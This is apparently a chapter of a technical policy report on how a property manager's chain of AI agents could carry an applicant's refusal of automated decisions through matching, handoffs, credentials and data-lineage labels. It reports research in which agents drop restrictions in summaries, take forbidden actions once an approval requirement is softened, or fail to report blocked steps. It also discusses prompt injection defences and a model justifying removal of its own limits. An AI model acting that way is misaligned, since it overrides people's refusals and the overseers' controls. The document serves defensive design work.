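The first four ratios multiply to about 149,000. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular registry entry belongs to a particular applicant are about one in a million, so multiplying the two gives odds of only 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance that the records belong to the same person. With the ZIP code, the odds rise to about 60 to 1, or a 98% chance. The calculation treats the details as independent, which is only roughly true, since neighbors often share surnames and first names go in and out of fashion.

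CalPrivacy first proposed a simpler rule for DROP. JD Supra's *CPPA Proposes Accessible Deletion Mechanism Regulations for Data Brokers* explains that a broker would have had to delete a person's data if more than 50% of the identifiers matched. Given a name, ZIP code and date of birth, a match on the name and ZIP code alone would have been enough. But two women called Maria Lopez can easily live in the same ZIP code. CalPrivacy published an objection that the rule was inconsistent with existing requirements for verifying requests. The agency dropped the rule, and in a later comment in the CalPrivacy file, an industry group welcomed the change as a way to avoid overly broad deletion.

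The final regulations require every identifier in a combined set to match. They also require hashing, which turns text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives an unrelated code. Brokers hash the name, date of birth and ZIP code separately, combine the codes, hash the result and look for it in the state's list. If Maria's surname differs, so does the final code, and the broker can't tell from it that her date of birth matched. An operator that wants to score partial matches therefore has to keep at least some identifiers separate.

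### What matching errors cost

Suppose the company's software correctly matches 97% of the 50,000 people who opted out. It misses the other 1,500, and the agents process their applications as usual. Suppose it also wrongly matches 0.5% of the 950,000 people who never opted out. That sends 4,750 of them to the human path, where a person decides each case. About one in eleven of the 53,250 people on the human path would then never have asked for it. At twenty minutes a file, these false matches take nearly 1,600 hours of staff time.

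The company could accept weaker matches. If it then found 99% of the opted-out people but wrongly matched 2% of the rest, it would miss only 500 and send 19,000 extra people to human reviewers. A false match does less damage here than in DROP, where it can delete a stranger's data, so a landlord can reasonably set a lower threshold than a data broker. But it can still hurt an applicant, who may wait two weeks for a reviewer and lose the flat to someone the agents approved on the first day.

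A false match is also easier for the company to notice than a missed one. Reviewers may find that an applicant never opted out, but a missed match looks just like an ordinary application. To estimate the match rate, the company needs pairs of records that it already knows belong to the same person, such as long-standing tenants who have changed their email address. It should also check who is missed, because people who changed their surname when they married, or whose names have several English spellings, will probably be missed more often than average.

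DROP handles uncertain matches sensibly. According to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*, when several people share one matched identifier, such as a family email address, the broker opts all of them out of sale, which they can reverse later, instead of deleting their data. A landlord could similarly pause any application with a probable match and ask the applicant to confirm it. The simplest protection is to put the opt-out on the application form, since a refusal given there needs no matching for that application. Leaving the opt-out box blank still shouldn't cancel an earlier refusal.

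### National registers and browser signals

Using a number that stays with a person for life avoids most of these errors. England's National Data Opt-Out lets patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. NHS England's *National data opt-out* explains that the health service records the choice against the patient's NHS number and keeps it there, even after death, unless the patient changes it. Because the choice is tied to the number, it still applies if the patient changes surname.

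Health organizations send a list of NHS numbers to a central service, which removes those of patients who have opted out and returns the rest, so they don't need a copy of the register. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* describes how the agency uses this service. The agency must release the data within 20 days of the check or run the check again. An organization can still work out who opted out by comparing the two lists, but only among patients it already has on file. The operator's registry needs a list of exceptions, as England's does. NHS England's *Understanding the national data opt-out* lists exceptions that include controlling communicable diseases, legal requirements and an overriding public interest.

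Landlords have no equivalent of the NHS number. They could require a Social Security number with each opt-out, but this would mean collecting sensitive data from people who want companies to do less with their data. The European Union has a similar problem with the European Health Data Space, which will let people opt out of the secondary use of their health records, including for research, from 2029. Each member state will run its own opt-out mechanism, and countries identify patients differently. The European Commission's *Consent, Access Restriction and Opt-out Management* calls for systems to manage opt-outs, delegated authority and legal exceptions in a consistent, auditable way.

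DROP lets people supply several identifiers instead of relying on a single number. It has six lists, including email addresses, phone numbers and mobile advertising IDs, and brokers must use every list that fits their data unless two would find the same people. DROP's main advantage is that one request covers companies the person has never heard of. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that close to 150 of about 570 brokers had reported receiving no deletion requests from Californians. By late August 2026, more than 500,000 people had registered with DROP, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). California has no similar register for automated decisions. One would help Maria, who may not know which vendor scores her.

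A broker that can't find someone reports "record not found", which may mean it has no data on them or the match failed. It must keep the person's identifiers and check new records against them. The property manager should do the same during a run. If Maria's personal phone number first appears in a reference letter that the intake agent opens later, that is a reason to search the registry again.

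Browser signals such as Global Privacy Control are linked to a device, so they can apply to people whose names the website doesn't know. CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026), a draft from October 8, would require a business to apply the signal to the browser or device and to any profile associated with it, including a pseudonymous one such as "user1234", but to the person only "if known". In one of the draft's examples, Caleb visits a website without logging in, so his signal covers that browser but not his account, because the business can't connect the two. In another, Noelle is logged in, so her signal covers her account and offline sales of her data. In a third, Angela sends the signal while logged in and later uses a device that doesn't send it, and the business may not treat its absence as consent.

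The basic rule is already in force. Alston & Bird (2026) expected the rulemaking to add examples on cookie IDs, IP addresses and other identifiers that link devices to pseudonymous profiles. CalPrivacy (2026) began the formal process on December 4 and will take comments until January 20, 2027. The signals would still cover only the sale and sharing of data, but the draft's treatment of Angela would suit the opt-out registry. If Maria refuses once and then applies from her work laptop without mentioning the refusal, it should still stand.

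### Keeping data about people who refused

An operator can't honor a refusal after deleting every trace of the person who made it. If the property manager erased Maria's entry, it would treat her next application as if she had never objected. CalPrivacy therefore tells data brokers to keep a "suppression list" of people who asked for deletion and to check new records against it before selling them. The list may contain only the minimum data necessary, and brokers may not use it for anything else.

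The minimum set of identifiers is hard to define because more identifiers make better matches. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) encourages people to add optional details, such as a vehicle identification number, for this reason. For a landlord, a name, date of birth, email address, phone number and ZIP code are probably enough. The landlord doesn't need to keep the bank statements to recognize Maria next time.

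Hashing the list gives less protection than it seems to, because anyone who has Maria's email address can hash it with the same algorithm and check whether the code appears in the list. Brokers find matches the same way. A screening company with millions of addresses could identify most of the people in a landlord's hashed registry and might treat their refusal as a warning sign. The landlord can avoid this by keeping the registry private and answering one query at a time, as England's central service does with its lists of NHS numbers. The ranking agent doesn't need the registry either, since it only has to receive a list that leaves Maria out.

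## Passing the opt-out from one agent to the next

The simplest way to honor Maria's refusal is to send her case to fewer agents. If the property manager leaves her off the list it gives the ranking agent, that agent needs no record of her refusal. Agents at other steps still handle her data, so they need to receive her limits with it. Her registry entry allows software to total her income, and the screening vendor could collect references from her previous landlords for an employee to read.

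The operator can give agents the limits set by a person's opt-out in three ways. It can attach the limits to every message about that person, have each agent check the registry before it acts, or build the limits into the credential that an agent presents when it uses a tool.

| | Attached to each message | Looked up in the registry | Built into the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A list of forbidden steps, next to the task | A case number and the step the agent is about to take | A signed token listing what the agent may do |
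| What comes out | The same list, for the recipient to apply and forward | "Allowed", "blocked" or "send to a person" | The tool runs or rejects the call |
| An agent drops it | Later agents continue as if she had never refused | Without the case number, later agents can't check | Later agents have no token, so protected tools reject them |
| The registry is offline | The list still arrives but may be out of date | The case waits or goes ahead unchecked | Existing tokens work until they expire |
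| The next agent belongs to another company | That company has to understand the list and follow it | That company needs access to the registry | The limits apply only to tools that check the token |

### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

Web developers have tried machine-readable privacy preferences for more than two decades. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C recommended in 2002, let websites describe their data practices in a format browsers could act on. Do Not Track was simpler. The browser added a header to each request, asking the site not to track the visitor. Both relied on websites' voluntary cooperation, and both failed, which Kochar and colleagues attribute to the lack of enforcement.

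Global Privacy Control (GPC) also works through a short header, `Sec-GPC: 1`, but it has legal force. California requires every browser to offer it from 2027, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over it. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance with GPC as improving steadily but slowly, whereas ITPro reported that it had worsened.

Participants at a privacy hackathon in Dublin also concluded that consent tools fail mainly at enforcement, according to a report by OpenAI (2026), which organized the event. Two teams proposed that a person's own agent should carry and enforce their preferences. Such an agent wouldn't help Maria much, because the agents handling her application work for the landlord. Section 7221 doesn't specify a format for passing an opt-out to vendors, so the landlord would have to agree on one with each vendor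 and make it binding by contract.

### Sticky policies

In the early 2000s, researchers at IBM and Hewlett-Packard developed "sticky policies", rules that stay attached to personal data when it moves between organizations. In Hewlett-Packard's design, the sender encrypts the data and attaches the policy. A recipient has to request the decryption key from a trusted third party, which first checks that the recipient accepts the policy. A recipient that removes or alters the policy can't get a working key.

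This protects the data only until the recipient decrypts it. The screening vendor's model has to read Maria's references as ordinary text, and after that nothing forces the vendor to attach the policy to the summary or score it produces. A sticky policy would still give the landlord a record of which companies accepted her limits that would be useful in a dispute.

### What users can refuse in current AI products

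Kochar and colleagues, including Sebastian Zimmeck, who helped write the GPC specification, have done the most detailed work on preference signals for agents. In their audit of 30 AI products, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to find policies and help pages, then checked the pages by hand. They counted 788 documented settings and actions that let someone stop or limit a practice. Of the 29 products to which each opt-out applied, 18 offered one for model training, 14 for the sale or sharing of data for advertising, and 7 for analytics and product improvement. The documentation gave the default for only 40% of the settings and actions. The audit didn't test whether any of them worked.

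The researchers' taxonomy has five categories, and 72% of the settings and actions fit into them:

- Presence: whether a company may add an agent to the user's software or run it in the background.
- Collection: what the agent may gather, including text the user deletes before sending.
- Use and sharing: whether the company may use the data for advertising, inference or training, pass it to other agents, or let employees read it.
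- Persistence: whether the agent may stay active after finishing its task.
- Autonomy: which decisions the agent may make without asking the user.

By default, the taxonomy allows only what the user's task requires, and the user must agree to anything more. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, notes that this is a proposed rule, which the work does not oblige companies to adopt.

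### Eight prototypes

Kochar and colleagues found no preference field in MCP or A2A, so they carried the user's preferences in the general-purpose metadata field that both protocols provide, using the GPC signal as their example. They built eight prototypes and compared how each behaved with and without the preferences.

| Task | What the preferences stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip to Japan | Saving the trip to a profile, logging it and reading the user's history | The user got the same itinerary |
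| Asking about blood pressure | Analytics, model training and drug advertising, each with its own setting | The user got the same answer |
| Using an office assistant | Two tools that the platform added after the user signed up | Tools the user had already accepted |
| Researching a phone on eight publishers' sites | Logging by publishers that honored the signal | The model provider's own logging |
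| Running eight web searches | Storing inferences about health, money and housing | The software still made the inferences |
| Polishing an email about a raise | Keeping the draft, the deleted text and inferences from them | The user got the same email |
| Chatting in two sessions | Recalling the first session in the second | Memory within each session |
| Booking a weekend trip | Any action the user hadn't allowed, unless the user approved it | Actions the user had allowed |

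In the phone example, an agent queried eight publishers at once through the model provider's middleware. It attached the user's preference to every query, and the publishers that honored it stopped logging. The provider's log stayed almost unchanged and still showed which publishers the agent contacted, in what order, and what it asked them. A signal addressed to the final recipients doesn't restrict the companies that relay it. In Maria's case, the property manager would also need terms with its model provider.

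The web search prototype's software inferred that a user might have a health condition, then discarded the inference without storing it. That may be enough for someone who objects to profiling. But if the vendor calculated Maria's score and then deleted it, the vendor would still have done what she refused, and an employee might have seen the score before it was deleted.

The prototypes show that a signal can pass through several agents and trigger a block, but the researchers built the demonstrations themselves, so we can't tell from them how often independent companies would honor a signal. The signals also carry only the choices of the agent's user, so none of the eight prototypes covers a refusal like Maria's.

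### A message to the screening vendor

The same metadata field can carry Maria's limits. In MCP it is called `_meta`. A company can offer an agent as an MCP tool, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. If the screening vendor did this, the property manager could send it the following request, shown here without the version and capability fields that MCP also requires:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
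  "id": "4417",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "collect_references",
    "arguments": { "case": "A-2093" },
    "_meta": {
      "com.example-lettings/limits": {
        "case": "A-2093",
        "forbidden": ["score", "rank", "decide"],
        "instead": "return references unscored",
        "decided_by": "leasing manager",
        "lifted_by": "landlord registry only",
        "pass_on": true
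      }
    }
  }
}
```

The name `com.example-lettings/limits` follows the Model Context Protocol specification, which recommends starting a custom field's name with the company's web domain in reverse. The specification also requires servers to treat every request independently, so the property manager can't state the limits once at the start of the week and assume they cover later requests.

MCP reserves another metadata key, `baggage`, for tracing software that copies labels from one service to the next. A developer could put Maria's limits there, and the software would forward them automatically. But it might also copy them into calls to companies that have nothing to do with her application.

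A vendor whose software doesn't recognize the `limits` field will probably ignore it, including any instruction inside it to reject the request, so the property manager has to find out beforehand whether the vendor supports it. A2A makes this easier through extensions, published additions to the protocol. Aion's *what are extensions* explains that an agent lists the extensions it supports on its agent card and that clients activate them for each request. The intake agent's software could check the vendor's card and withhold Maria's case if it didn't list an extension for refusals.

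An agent can also declare an extension required, and according to A2A's documentation, it should then reject requests that don't activate that extension. A screening vendor could use this to require every landlord to state whether any limits apply. Companies that route traffic through a gateway also need to check its settings. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can reject messages without a particular extension, but can also strip extensions from messages as they pass through. One wrong setting could remove the refusals from all of a company's traffic.

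### Why software should write the limits

An orchestrator's model usually writes the task description for each subagent. Relying on the model to mention Maria's refusal there is risky because it may leave the refusal out, and the subagent sees only what the description contains. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.8 that asked a coding subagent to build a tool for reviewing contracts. The orchestrator had the name of the field that would contain each contract but left it out of the task description. The subagent guessed other names, and the finished tool never read the contract.

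Restrictions seem especially easy to lose. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarized a conversation for another. The conversations contained facts the second agent needed and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". A model judge scored how well the summaries preserved the facts and the limits, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). With GPT-5-mini, a 25-word cap on the summary lowered the score for limits from 0.95 to 0.69, while the score for facts stayed above 0.99. Two open models showed the same pattern. Labeling the limits as instructions instead of context made no consistent difference.

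The wording of a limit affected whether the second agent followed it. GPT-5-mini revealed the sensitive information in 35 of 48 tests when the summary only advised discretion, and in 2 of 48 when it stated an explicit restriction. When Wang and colleagues instead gave the agent a correct structured field listing who could receive each fact, it revealed nothing in 48 tests. The field helped only when its contents were right, since the agent leaked in 44 tests when they reversed the permissions.

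A handoff can also mention a restriction without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that an agent had to pause until someone gave approval. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality, and the next agent requested the forbidden action. Across a set of weakened handoffs, agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. This rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four items: the instruction to stop, the condition for continuing, the person responsible and a permitted alternative. Omitting only the instruction to stop raised the rate to 7.0%, while omitting any one of the others left it at zero.

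These rates probably overstate the danger in an ordinary workflow, because Sun and colleagues told the agents to rely on the handoff and treat mere caveats as non-binding. But the four items are easy to include, and the example message to the vendor contains all of them.

The property manager can avoid many of these losses by having ordinary software copy the limits from the registry into each outgoing message. Adding a digital signature would let the recipient detect any later change. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), A2A lets companies sign agent cards but defines no such protection for messages. But a signature can't correct a mistake made before signing. In the paper's tests without an attacker, two of three small models broke requirements slightly more often with signed lists than with ordinary structured messages, though the researchers didn't test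 the difference for statistical significance. When they gave Qwen3-8B a correct list instead of one that a model had extracted, the remaining violations disappeared. A registry entry that staff have checked with Maria is close to such a correct list.

The next agent also has to report back when a limit stops it. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent looking up economic growth figures couldn't open a World Bank page because of the site's rules on automated access. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending similar requests. If the screening vendor returned an empty score for Maria without an explanation, the orchestrator might treat it as a technical fault and send her details to a second vendor. A response such as "not scored: restricted case" would let the orchestrator send her file to an employee instead.

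### Checking the registry at each step

With a lookup, an agent's software sends the registry a case number and the step it is about to take, such as "score A-2093", and the registry returns an answer for that step alone. A lookup picks up a refusal that arrived after the task began, whereas a message contains only what the registry held when the software created the message. Every agent still needs the case number, since an agent with only a name and an income would have to repeat the uncertain matching that the property manager has already done.

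The operator has to decide what happens when the registry is down. Kochar and colleagues recommend that a queued job check the current preference when it starts, and they note that holding the job during an outage preserves the restriction but causes a delay. The property manager would have to hold every application, because its software couldn't identify which applicants had refused. A recent copy of the registry would reduce the disruption, because the software could immediately send cases with a recorded refusal to an employee. The other cases should still wait, because those applicants may have refused since the last update.

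An outside vendor also needs a way to query the registry. The landlord can limit those queries to case numbers it has given the vendor, so the vendor can't search for other tenants. If the vendor hires another company, that company needs access too. The registry would then log who asked about Maria and when. A missing query would suggest that the vendor skipped the check, though a logged query doesn't prove that the vendor followed the answer.

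### Credentials that can only become narrower

Whichever design the operator uses, a subagent may add restrictions but never remove them. Suppose the registry forbids a set of steps F₀ for Maria's case, and the first agent adds its own restrictions A₁. The next agent receives F₁ = F₀ ∪ A₁, which contains everything in both sets. If that agent adds A₂, the one after it receives F₂ = F₁ ∪ A₂. If Maria applies jointly with a partner who hasn't opted out, her restrictions cover the joint file. If she changes her mind, the registry has to issue a new set, and no agent may edit the old one.

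When limits are attached to a message, the operator can prevent agents from dropping any by comparing each outgoing list with the incoming one and blocking the message if anything is missing, but only on its own systems. Some credentials make it technically impossible even for another company to remove a restriction.

Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a piece of text into a code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K:

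- t₀ = HMAC(K, "case A-2093")
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "no scoring, ranking or deciding")
- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "references only")

The property manager gives the intake agent the first two pieces of text and t₁. The intake agent can use t₁ as the key to add "references only", which produces t₂, and then pass the longer token to a subagent. It can't recover t₀ from t₁, so it can't create a valid token without the ban on scoring. When a subagent presents the token, the tool's software recalculates the chain from K. It rejects the call if the codes differ or the call breaks any restriction.

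Checking a macaroon requires K, which the landlord wouldn't want to give to a vendor. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check without the secret key. A third option is OAuth token exchange, in which an agent asks a central service for a new token before each delegation. The service can record every handoff, but agents can't delegate while it is offline.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) combined these ideas in a program that checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a subagent controlled by an attacker could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product, and they tested their own program in an artificial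 environment. The speed is still believable because a check needs only a few short calculations.

Current agent software offers little of this by default. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three popular frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. MCP's authorization rules tie a token to one server but provide no way to narrow its scope at each handoff. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that MCP has no ready way to revoke authority across a chain of agents, which matters when someone opts out during a run. An MCP token also rests on the user's consent, which here would be the leasing employee's, not Maria's. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for verifiable delegation, cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers in which none had authentication.

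A token controls which tools an agent can use, but a language model needs no tool to compare Maria with other applicants once their details are in its context window. A token for the weekly run also covers many applicants, so the software has to check which case each call concerns. If the ranking agent sends a table of incomes with no case numbers, the check can't detect that one row is Maria's. The landlord gets more protection from tokens that cover a single case and tools that accept only one case at a time.

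Restrictions that nobody can remove also make mistakes harder to correct. A cautious subagent might add "do not share this file", which would lock out the property manager who has to read it. The manager should therefore open the file with their own credential, not one that has passed through the agents.

### What each vendor learns from an opt-out

Telling a vendor that a person has opted out gives the vendor another fact about that person. Apple removed Do Not Track from its Safari browser in 2019 because websites could use the setting to help identify visitors. Kochar and colleagues similarly point out that their phone prototype turned the opt-out itself into tracked data by recording whether the signal was set.

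The risk to Maria is greater because few applicants refuse. If 5% do, a batch of 20 applications contains one refusal on average, and a vendor that receives a restriction on one case can easily tell which applicant refused. A vendor that serves hundreds of landlords could compile a list of applicants who refused and sell it. California's ban on retaliation would do little for Maria because she would struggle to prove that a later rejection came from such a list.

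The landlord can reduce this risk by sending restrictions without giving the reason. In the example message, the landlord asks for unscored references without mentioning an opt-out. A landlord might want unscored references for many reasons, and the vendor doesn't need to know Maria's to comply. The landlord could use the same wording whenever it orders references alone, so that her case looks like the others. It should send nothing to vendors that have no part in her application.

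When section 7221 requires the landlord to tell a vendor about a late opt-out, the contract should prohibit the vendor from using that notice for anything except compliance.

Companies between the landlord and the vendor may see the restrictions too. Kochar and colleagues cite a study of 428 services that route requests to AI models. Nine of the services inserted malicious code, and 17 accessed cloud credentials belonging to the study's researchers. Most of the services came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rates may not apply to the large providers a property company would normally use. Kochar and colleagues recommend avoiding any route on which an intermediary's stated data practices conflict with the person's preferences, even if this leaves fewer services or delays the task.

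## Tracking the person's data through summaries, scores and memory

The property manager's software can apply a restriction on Maria's case only to data it can identify as part of that case. Her bank statements carry her case number, but the income figure that the subagent calculates from them may be stored in a table without it. To apply her opt-out to that figure, the property manager needs data lineage, a record of where data came from, what software did to it and what else was derived from it.

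### From the bank statement to the letter

Lineage records are usually graphs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard vocabulary for such graphs, with three kinds of points. An entity is a thing such as a document or a number. An activity, such as running a program, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, according to the standard as quoted in the documentation for the Python library prov. An agent can be a person, an organization or a piece of software, so "actor" is a clearer word here. The lines between the points have names such as *used*, *wasGeneratedBy* and *wasDerivedFrom*.

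Maria's graph is easiest to follow backwards from her rejection letter. The letter agent wrote it from the ordered list, which the ranking agent produced from a table of scores and incomes for 200 applicants. Maria's score came from the vendor's screening run, which used her identity details and her income figure. The income subagent calculated that figure from her bank statements. Each run is an activity linked to an actor, which is the vendor for the screening and the property manager for everything else. Followed forwards from the bank statements, the graph leads to the income figure, the score, the list and the letters to all 200 applicants.

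OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, builds a similar graph while the software runs. When a job starts or finishes, it sends an event that identifies the job, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote. An event can also list which input columns contributed to each output column, and whether they supplied values or only affected sorting and filtering. The sorting category suits a ranking, because Maria's score affects the position of other applicants' rows without appearing in them. But the standard describes tables and columns, not individual rows. An event would show that the ranking came from the score table but not whether Maria was in it, so the property manager also has to keep a case number in every row.

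Neither standard was designed for language models. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV with AI agents, their tools and each call to a model, so that someone can trace an output back to its prompt and input data. For Maria's income figure, the graph would include the prompt for her average monthly income and the four files sent with it.

### Combining restrictions

A lineage graph doesn't block anything by itself. To enforce an opt-out, software can attach a label to each piece of data, listing the uses it doesn't allow. When a step combines several inputs, the output gets every restriction that any of them had:

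L(output) = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ

Some systems instead label data with its permitted readers, and allow a text drawn from several inputs to be read only by those who may read all of them. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

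Maria's bank statements have the label {score, rank, decide}. The income figure comes only from those statements, so it gets the same label. The leasing manager can read the figure, but the software can't send it to the vendor for scoring.

If the vendor scored her before she opted out, the score gets her restrictions too, along with any the vendor adds. For example, if the vendor bans showing the score to outsiders, its label becomes {score, rank, decide, disclose}. The ranking agent can't use the score because the label includes "rank".

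The rule causes trouble when the ranking agent combines Maria's record with those of 199 applicants who have no restrictions. The whole list is then labeled {score, rank, decide}, and the letter agent can't use it for anybody. Security researchers call this over-marking "label creep". It would be common in large batches. If 5% of applicants opt out independently of one another, the chance that a batch of 200 has no opt-outs is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Even if only one applicant in 200 opts out, about 63% of batches would have at least one.

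### Limiting over-marking

Finer labels help when each person's data stays separate. In a table of 200 income figures, the software can label Maria's row and leave the other 199 unrestricted. They help less with a ranking. The software could attach "no ranking for case A-2093" to one line of the list and use the rest, but the agent would already have compared Maria with everybody else, and deleting her line afterwards wouldn't undo that.

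An operator can also let someone remove a label when the output no longer affects the person who objected. Suppose the property manager wants the average income of all 200 applicants for a report on local rents. Maria's income slightly affects the average, but the report won't be used to make decisions about her, so an employee could reasonably approve it without her label. The approval should cover only that report, because the manager could later use the same average as a cutoff for applications. A model shouldn't be able to approve such a removal, because it could generate a justification for removing any label that kept it from finishing a task.

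For a ranking, the best solution is to keep Maria's record out of the batch. The software checks the labels before the run and includes only the other 199 records, so the resulting list has no restrictions. Someone then has to compare Maria with the ranked applicants, which is the human decision she asked for.

### How Meta tracks data

Meta uses lineage and labels on a far larger scale. It originally used lineage to find the datasets that needed protection, then checked permissions whenever someone opened one. Auditing so many datasets became too much work, so the company switched to information-flow control, in which software checks the labels each time data moves (Meta, 2024).

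*How Meta Discovers Data Flows via Lineage at Scale*, by Meta (2025), follows the religion that a user enters in a Facebook Dating profile. One set of tools analyzes source code to predict where the data could go. Another samples data from running services and compares what goes in with what comes out. If "Buddhist" goes in and a log contains "Buddhist", the tools record a flow with high confidence. If two religions go in and the log contains only "count: 2", the tools find no match and send the possible flow to human reviewers. Meta first had to spend several years cataloging millions of datasets and other assets. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, by Jha and Aydin, describes a graph that now has billions of connections.

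The enforcement system, Policy Zones, applies the combining rule by requiring data to have restrictions at least as strict as those of its sources, according to a separate post by Meta (2025). The software analyzes each database query to find its inputs and outputs and blocks any flow that breaks the rule. It also checks users' consent trillions of times per hour. Meta also ran into label creep, because a query that touched restricted data only incidentally would restrict everything computed from it. Its engineers can use a controlled process called reclassification to stop a label from spreading, and they can simulate a new label's effects before enforcing it.

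These are Meta's own descriptions, and it says it measures how much of its data the lineage covers but gives no figure. The "count: 2" example is the most relevant to Maria because an average income of $3,150 probably appears nowhere in her bank statements, so comparing text would miss the connection. A property company has an advantage over Meta because it has only a few agents to connect and can attach the case number when the application arrives.

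### Why language models are difficult to track

A database query names the columns it uses, so software can identify its inputs by reading the query. A language model computes each word of its answer from everything in its context window, and nobody can reliably tell from the answer which parts mattered. If the window contains 200 applications and the model writes that another applicant has "a comparatively strong income", Maria's figure may have contributed to the word "comparatively". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent security, draws the same lesson from recent defenses, which have to deal with the influence of data as well as its content.

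The cautious solution is to give each answer the labels of everything in the context window. Costa and colleagues do this by default. This catches every dependence on text in the window, but once Maria's file is there, her restrictions apply to everything the model writes afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label a model's context among the field's unsolved challenges.

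Costa and colleagues also describe another group's less restrictive method, in which software estimates which messages influenced an answer and then has the model write a new answer from those messages alone. The shorter label is accurate even if the estimate was poor, because the model wrote the final answer without receiving the other messages.

Another option is to trace the data after the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to determine whether data from a particular source affected a particular action. In 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real data flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. On a combined measure of both rates, it scored 0.928, against 0.522 for the label-tracking system of Costa and colleagues. NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark themselves. Because the tool works after the run, it can't stop a letter from going out,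 but it could help the property manager find outputs that need correcting.

### Tracking labels outside the model

Several systems avoid the problem by keeping restricted data away from the model that chooses the next step. Researchers designed them to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent will read, but the same data tracking can also enforce an opt-out.

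CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program before it has seen any of the documents. A second model reads the documents but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program, records which values each result came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. For Maria's case, the program might look like this:

```python
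statements = read_files("A-2093/bank")   # label: no score, rank, decide
income = reader_model("average monthly income", statements)  # same label
show_to_manager(income)                  # the rules allow this
order_score("A-2093", income)            # the interpreter stops here
```

The label belongs to the variable `income`, so it survives however the reader model words its answer.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) both study systems in which several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of where data came from when one agent passes it to another. If the orchestrator pastes a value into its instructions to a subagent, the subagent treats the value as part of a new, trusted request. Their extension, multi-CaMeL,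 sends instructions and data separately and keeps the record of the data's origin.

The protection makes agents less capable, partly because the planning model must write its program without seeing the documents' contents. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered success rates by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any rules about data use, so any tasks that such rules blocked would add to the loss.

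Costa and colleagues at Microsoft call their system FIDES. It shows the model ordinary data directly and hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would add restrictions to the whole conversation. They tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
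|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks that simple labeling lost, except in travel, where the rules rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. The rules were meant to stop some of the lost tasks, such as following payment instructions from an untrusted file.

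A leasing office could reduce these drawbacks by using a system like FIDES only for restricted cases and running its usual agents for everyone else. But it would have to change how FIDES treats short answers. FIDES can relax its rules when the reader model's answer is very short, such as yes or no, because an attacker can't fit instructions into one bit. A yes or no to "should we accept this applicant?" is what Maria refused, so the rules for her case have to depend on the question's content, not the answer's length.

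Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes labels for trust and confidentiality, so an operator would have to add one for opt-outs. By default, the framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgot to label the tool that opens bank statements would leave Maria's data unrestricted. Microsoft is also considering letting labels fade when the agent compacts its context. That could reduce over-marking, but a summary of Maria's file is still derived from her data and should keep her restrictions.

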